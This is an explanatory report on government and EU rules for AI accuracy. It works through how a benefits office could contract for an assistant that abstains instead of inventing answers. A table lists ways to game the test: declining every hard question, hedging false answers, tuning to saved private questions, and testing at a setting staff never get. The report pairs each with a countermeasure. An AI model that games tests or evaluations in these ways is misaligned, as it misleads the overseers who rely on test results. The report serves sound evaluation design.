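GSA removed most mentions of "unbiased AI principles" from the final clause, along with the ban on encoding partisan judgments. Its spokesperson said the revisions clarified definitions and took account of comments. Will's *'Hallelujah'* (2026) reports that Jessica Tillipman, who studies government procurement law at George Washington University, welcomed the changes. But the government can still test for "unsolicited ideological content", and Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation said she couldn't tell exactly what that phrase means. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thought the remaining duty of accuracy and objectivity still left some room for political pressure, though much less than the drafts had.

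Three-way scoring would help with vagueness on questions that have settled answers, such as the date of a ruling, because both sides could check the reference answer and agree on what counts as wrong. On a contested question, whoever writes the reference answer decides which models look truthful, and the scoring method can't prevent this. If the test is secret, outsiders can't see whether the choice of reference answers has skewed the results.

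### Article 15 of the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates products whether or not a government buys them. Article 15 requires "high-risk" systems to reach a level of accuracy appropriate to their purpose and to maintain it throughout their lifetime. The provider must declare the accuracy level and the relevant metrics in the instructions for use.

High-risk uses include hiring, credit scoring and helping judges research the law. A similar research tool built for a private law firm usually wouldn't be covered.

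The duty to declare a metric is stricter than the minimum in M-26-04, which lets a vendor leave out accuracy scores. But Article 15 sets no minimum score, specifies no metric and doesn't separate abstentions from errors. Suppose a high-risk system got the same results as Claude Fable 5.2 on AA-Omniscience, with 79 right answers, 12 wrong answers and 9 other responses per 100 questions. Its provider could declare either its accuracy, 79%, or its attempted accuracy, 87%, and neither figure alone shows how often a user would receive a false answer. The Act does direct the European Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods, which could eventually fill this gap.

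Providers don't have to make these declarations yet. Article 15 was due to apply from August 2, 2026, but EU legislators agreed in 2026 to postpone the high-risk rules. The rules are now due to apply from December 2, 2027, for listed uses such as hiring, and from August 2, 2028, for AI in products already covered by EU safety laws, such as elevators.

### Official guidance on benchmarks

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) issued a draft guide in January 2026, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*. It covers choosing a benchmark, running it and reporting the results. The guide is voluntary and lets evaluators choose their own measures, so they could follow it and still report only accuracy. Like Article 15, it doesn't require evaluators to count abstentions separately from errors.

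NIST's 2024 profile of generative AI risks comes closer with its definition of "confabulation", which covers false content that a model presents confidently. The definition excludes admissions of ignorance and probably clearly hedged mistakes too. But the profile describes confabulation as a risk to manage and gives no rule for scoring it. The profile is part of NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, which the GSA's March draft named as a guide for contractors' documentation. A contractor could therefore reasonably include a three-way score there.

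### Where a three-way score would count as evidence

The duties differ in how well the shares of correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions would support a claim of compliance:

| Duty | Value of a three-way score |
|---|---|
| Supply a model or system card (M-26-04) | Suitable content, but optional |
| Supply results on ambiguous and straightforward questions, if an agency requests them (M-26-04) | Strong, if the vendor reports the two kinds of question separately |
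| Report a change that makes the model less truthful (GSA) | Strong, if the same test covers both versions |
| Make reasonable efforts toward accuracy (GSA) | Partial, because it measures results and not effort |
| Acknowledge uncertainty where information is incomplete or contradictory (executive order and GSA) | Partial, and only on questions of that kind |
| Declare accuracy and its metrics (Article 15) | Strong, if the questions match the system's purpose |
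| Avoid ideological bias (executive order) | None on its own |

Factual tests such as SimpleQA offer almost no evidence on the uncertainty duty, because every question has a settled answer. An agency would need some questions with missing information and some on which reliable sources conflict. It would also have to decide whether an answer that explains the conflict between sources counts as correct or as an abstention. AbstentionBench often counts such answers as abstentions, while a tax office might consider them correct.

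A three-way score also doesn't measure whether a cited document supports the answer, which matters if an agency requires the model to cite its sources. Measuring that requires claim-by-claim checking, as in HalluHard. None of these rules includes a passing score, so a measured fabrication rate can't establish a breach unless the contract sets a maximum rate.

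## Writing an abstention requirement into a purchase: a worked example

Suppose a county benefits office wants an AI assistant to answer its caseworkers' questions about income limits, deadlines and the evidence a claimant must supply. Caseworkers now spend about ten minutes finding each answer in the rulebook. None of the government rules above sets a maximum number of wrong answers, so the office has to choose one itself. The office and its costs are invented, but the models and test results are real.

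### From the cost of a mistake to a penalty

A right answer saves a caseworker ten minutes. If the assistant abstains, the caseworker looks up the answer as before, so the office gains and loses almost nothing. The cost of a wrong answer depends on whether anyone notices. Suppose a caseworker who notices it loses ten minutes, and one who doesn't makes a wrong decision that takes 210 minutes to reverse. If caseworkers miss one wrong answer in ten, the average cost is

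0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 210 = 30 minutes.

That is three times what a right answer saves, so the error penalty *L* is 3 and the confidence threshold is 75%. The penalty is very sensitive to how many errors the staff miss:

| Wrong answers that staff miss | Average cost | Penalty *L* | Threshold *t* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 20 minutes | 2 | 67% |
| 1 in 10 | 30 minutes | 3 | 75% |
| 1 in 5 | 50 minutes | 5 | 83% |

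The office could estimate this share by giving a few caseworkers a batch of answers with some known errors and counting how many they miss. The share may well rise once people get used to an assistant that is usually right.

Counting only staff time leaves out the harm to the claimant. A family that the office wrongly turns down might miss a month's rent, while the office loses only an afternoon. This harm is hard to quantify, but leaving it out values it at zero, so the office should treat 3 as a low estimate.

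### Which model the penalty favors

The results for AA-Omniscience version 1.1 are enough for a first comparison. Artificial Analysis lists Claude Fable 5.2 at its "high" setting with an accuracy of 77% and a net score of 64, which means 13 wrong answers per 100 questions. According to Artificial Analysis, Gemini 4 Carbon, also at "high", had an accuracy of 58%, a hallucination rate of 11% and a net score of 54 in October, or about 4.5 wrong answers per 100. (The 4% rate discussed earlier is for its "medium" setting.) The older Gemini 4 Argon answered 48% of questions correctly and about 2% incorrectly.

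| Model, "high" setting | Right | Wrong | Score at *L* = 2 | Score at *L* = 3 | Score at *L* = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 77 | 13 | **51** | 38 | 12 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58 | 4.5 | 49 | **44.5** | 35.5 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48 | 2 | 44 | 42 | **38** |

Each model comes first at one of the three penalties. To find where Carbon overtakes Claude, set their scores equal:

77 − 13*L* = 58 − 4.5*L*, so *L* = 19 / 8.5 ≈ 2.2.

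This corresponds to a threshold of about 69%. Argon overtakes Carbon at a penalty of about 4, or a threshold of 80%. With the costs assumed here, Claude is the best choice if caseworkers miss less than about 6% of wrong answers, and Argon is best if they miss more than about 15%.

These crossovers are approximate. Rounding in the published figures could put the first anywhere from about 2.0 to 2.5. Using Claude's "max" setting, with 79 right and 12 wrong, moves that crossover to about 2.8. But that setting averaged 231 seconds to start its answer in Artificial Analysis's tests, which would take nearly four of the ten minutes the office hopes to save.

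The ranking might also change if the models knew the penalty, which the AA-Omniscience prompt doesn't state. Suppose Claude were told that a wrong answer loses three points, and it withheld 15 of its least certain answers, nine of which were wrong. With 71 right and 4 wrong, it would score 59, well above Carbon's 44.5. In the *Nature* experiment by Kalai and colleagues, all four models abstained more as the stated penalty rose, though not enough. The office should therefore state its penalty in the assistant's standing instructions and run its own comparison.

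The office should also check which models it can buy. In late October, Google was offering Carbon only to selected users. Gemini 4 Neon, which followed in November, was publicly available at launch, but the office would need to test whether it abstains as readily as Carbon.

### A cap on wrong answers and a floor on right ones

The office could require a minimum score at *L* = 3, but very different models can get the same score. A model with 90 right answers and 10 wrong ones scores 60, and so does one with 66 right and 2 wrong. If the office fully trusted its penalty, it would have no reason to prefer one over the other. But the penalty is a rough estimate, and wrong answers mostly hurt claimants, while the office benefits from the time saved. A separate cap on wrong answers protects claimants if the penalty is too low.

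By itself, a cap on wrong answers would favor useless products like the tiny MiniCPM5-1B, which gave few wrong answers because it declined nearly every question. The contract therefore also needs a minimum for right answers.

Suppose the office sets the cap at 4 wrong answers per 100 questions and the floor at 60 right ones. A product that just meets both limits scores 60 − 12 = 48 points, or 480 minutes of staff time saved, per 100 questions. If caseworkers ask 1,000 questions a month, they receive up to 40 wrong answers. If they fail to catch one in ten of those, they make about four wrong decisions a month, which the manager should consider before signing.

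On AA-Omniscience, none of the three models meets both limits. Claude gives too many wrong answers, Argon gives too few right ones, and Carbon narrowly misses both limits. The assistant would be able to search the rulebook, which should help. A pilot with about 100 questions would show whether the limits are realistic.

### The office's own questions

AA-Omniscience is a reasonable way to choose which products to try, but a poor guide to how well they would handle one county's housing rules. Models answer its questions without documents, whereas the assistant's errors would often come from the search system. If the database still contains last year's rulebook, the assistant might quote an old income limit accurately and still be wrong. The test should therefore run on the finished product, with the documents, instructions and search tools the caseworkers will have, and include some recently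 changed rules.

The office can take most of its questions from old emails and help-desk records, after removing personal details. It should try out different instructions on a separate practice set, because wording adjusted to suit the test questions may not work as well on others.

The real test questions should stay private. Artificial Analysis (2026) said it added more private test sets to its Intelligence Index in September to prevent gaming. By October, 60% of the index depended on private questions or answers (Artificial Analysis, 2026). The office could still publish its grading rules and 20 sample questions.

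Some questions should be unanswerable until the caseworker supplies a missing fact. For example, a caseworker asks whether a mother of two who earns $3,000 a month qualifies for a housing supplement, but the income limit depends on how many people live with her. The assistant may assume a household of three because she has two children. A second version of the question gives the household size. Testing both versions catches assistants that always answer as well as those that always ask for more information.

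### What a paired test found in September 2026

Earn Honest Dollar's *Calling the AI bluff* used this kind of pairing to test software that extracts facts from web pages. In each of its 42 pairs, one page had a row containing the requested fact, and the other was the same page without that row. Both pages also had a decoy, such as an old price ("Was $493.00") when the software had to find the current price, or a fact-checker's name when it had to find the author's. On the page without the fact, the right response was to leave the field empty.

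Sixteen language models each did the task with and without an instruction that told them to leave missing fields empty and ended with "Do not guess." The instruction reduced the share of missing fields they filled with invented values from 70.7% (405 of 573) to 20.2% (116 of 574). All 16 improved, though by very different amounts. GPT-5.6 Sol went from 30 invented values to 6, while Solar Pro 4 went from 35 to 19.

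The comparison between models is much weaker than the result for the instruction, because each model had at most 36 scored fields. Gemini 3.8 Flash invented values for 1 of 36 fields and GPT-5.6 Sol for 6 of 36, but their 95% ranges overlap (0.5–14.2% and 7.9–31.9%). The traps also came from only seven types of page, so the real uncertainty is even greater if a model handles similar pages in similar ways.

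The test also included three paid extraction services. Firecrawl invented values for 24 of 36 missing fields, each time by copying the decoy. GPT-6 Luna, a cheap model given the text of the fetched page, invented values for 5 of 36. The services ran on free tiers, so their paid versions may do better. ScrapingBee had no place for a standing instruction, so the testers put the rule in each field's description. The benefits office should check that any product it considers will accept its standing instructions.

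Earn an Honest Dollar runs a marketplace where AI agents buy services from one another, so it benefits if people believe cheap tests can identify good sellers. But it publishes the counts and a frank list of limitations, including that it wrote the pages itself and ran each contestant only once. The most important gap for a buyer is that the results table covers only the pages where the fact was missing. The instruction "Do not guess" may have made some models leave fields empty even when the page contained the answer, which the office's minimum for correct answers would catch.

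### How many questions

If the assistant makes no errors in 300 questions, its true error rate could still be about 1%. A model with that rate would answer 300 questions without a mistake about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049). With no errors, dividing 3 by the number of questions gives a quick estimate of how high the true rate could be.

Comparing two products takes more. Let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be their true error rates. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is none, the number of questions per product is roughly

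*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)².

| Error rates to tell apart | Questions per product |
|---|---|
| 13% and 4.5% (Claude and Carbon, above) | About 170 |
| 8% and 4% | About 550 |
| 4% and 2% | About 1,140 |

The office should put the same questions to both products and compare them on the questions that only one gets wrong. If the products share half of the better one's errors, telling a 4% error rate from a 2% rate takes about 780 questions instead of 1,140. That is still a lot for a small office, and it may be better to treat two close products as tied and choose on price.

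Repeating questions measures consistency. *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind test called Humanity's First Exam, which measures how often models get easy questions right every time. The leading model scored 92.4%. The office could ask 50 of its questions ten times each to find answers that change, but it shouldn't count the 500 answers as separate questions in the calculation above.

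### Checking the grader

A language model can sort hundreds of replies cheaply, but its mistakes could decide whether a product passes. The September test gives some idea of how common those mistakes are. When the testers asked GPT-6 Luna whether a page supported each extracted value, it caught 38 of 49 invented values and rejected none of 47 correct ones. A smaller checker, Jev 1.13, caught only 23 of the 49. It missed every case in which the extractor had given a recipe's cooking, resting or total time as its preparation time. Benefits rules also contain many similar values that are easy to confuse.

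Suppose the office's test has 600 answerable questions, so a 4% cap allows 24 wrong answers. A grader that caught 38 out of every 49 errors would report 24 when the true number was about 31. Rejecting correct answers could matter just as much. A grader that rejected none of 47 correct values could still have a false-rejection rate of up to about 6%. At that rate, a product that answered all 600 questions correctly would appear to have more than 35 wrong answers and would fail. The office's grader should be more accurate than these checkers because it has a reference answer for each question, but the office can't assume it is accurate enough.

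Two caseworkers should therefore regrade every reply marked wrong and a random 300 of the others, without seeing the machine's grade or the product's name. If they find a pattern of mistakes, they should fix the grading instructions and run the grader again on all the replies.

The grader's maker also matters when the office compares products from competing companies. For some of its other tests, Artificial Analysis uses judges from three companies to reduce bias toward any one company's models. It always assigns a given check to the same judge, so that all models face the same standard. AA-Omniscience uses a single grader, made by OpenAI.

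### Retesting after an update

A product that passes in January may contain a different model by March. Neon was Google's fourth model in seven weeks, according to Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). Constantin's *‘3x the speed and 60% of the cost’* (2026) reported that Neon replaced Argon in the Gemini app. An office that chose Argon for its caution and used it through the app would have been switched to a model it had never tested. The contract would need to name the effort level as well as the model, because Neon alone has four effort levels.

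The retest should record right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, because tracking only one can mislead. According to Artificial Analysis (2026), Claude Opus 5 attempted 87.8% of AA-Omniscience questions and Claude Fable 5.1 attempted 93.4%. An office that switched from Opus 5 to Fable 5.1 and tracked only abstentions might have worried about the drop, although Fable 5.1 gave about as many wrong answers and was more accurate. An office that tracked only the net score would have missed the rise in wrong answers from Claude Fable 5 to Fable 5.1.

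Small changes between versions will often be due to chance. On 600 questions, a rise from 12 wrong answers to 18 is well within normal variation, so the contract should apply the original cap and floor again rather than require each version to do at least as well as the last. Running the test costs little. In September, putting 84 pages through a model cost between 0.3 and 17 cents. The main expense is staff time. Writing 800 questions at 15 minutes each takes 200 hours, so neighboring counties with similar rules could share the work.

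### How a vendor could game the terms

Most of these tactics would satisfy the wording of a contract without helping a caseworker:

| Term | Tactic | Countermeasure |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on wrong answers | Decline everything difficult | Floor on right answers |
| Cap on wrong answers | Add "probably" to every guess | Grade a hedged false answer as wrong |
| Floor on right answers | List several possible answers | Give no credit unless the reply settles on one |
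| Abstention on unanswerable questions | Ask for more details every time | Include the complete version of each question |
| Private questions | Save them during the first test and tune the product to them | Ban retention in the contract and replace a third of the questions before each retest |
| Named model and setting | Run the test at high effort and give staff a cheaper setting | Test through ordinary staff accounts, unannounced |
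| Notice of changes | Leave the model alone but change the search system | Define a change to include documents, search and instructions |

The office can't fully prevent a vendor from saving the questions, since they have to pass through the vendor's computers. Comparing the product's results on old and new questions at each retest gives some protection. If the product does much better on the old questions, and the caseworkers judge the new ones to be no harder, the vendor has probably used the old ones.

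A vendor could lose the contract because of a bad reference answer, so it should be able to see and dispute any reply that counted against it. The office would then have to retire that question.

### A sample requirement

A lawyer would need to add definitions and remedies, but the main terms could fit on a page:

1. **Product.** The supplier will provide the named model at the named effort setting, with the office's documents and standing instructions. Those instructions will tell the assistant that a wrong answer costs three times what a right answer gains.
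2. **Test.** The office will ask 800 private questions through ordinary staff accounts. Of these, 600 will have an answer in the rules, and 200 will lack a fact that the assistant needs. The supplier will not keep the questions or train on them.
3. **Grading.** The office will grade each reply as right, wrong or no answer. A false answer counts as wrong even if it comes with a warning. A list of possible answers that doesn't settle on one counts as no answer. The office will count safety refusals as no answer and report them separately.
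4. **Passing.** On the 600 answerable questions, the assistant must give at least 360 right answers and no more than 24 wrong ones. On the other 200, it must invent an answer no more than 20 times.
5. **Checking.** Two caseworkers will regrade every wrong answer and a random 300 of the other replies. The supplier may dispute any grade within ten working days.
6. **Changes.** The supplier will give the office 30 days' access to a new version before changing the model, setting, search system or instructions. The office will repeat the test before accepting the change, and at least every six months.
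7. **Failure.** If the product fails, the supplier will fix it or restore the last version that passed within 30 days. Otherwise the office may end the contract without a fee.

A product with a true error rate of 3% on the answerable questions would meet the cap of 24 about 93% of the time, and one with a true rate of 6% would meet it only about 2% of the time. At exactly 4%, a product would pass about half the time, so a sensible supplier would aim for 3% or less. If the test were half as long, with a cap of 12, the 6% product would pass about 8% of the time, and the 3% product would fail more often than on the full test.
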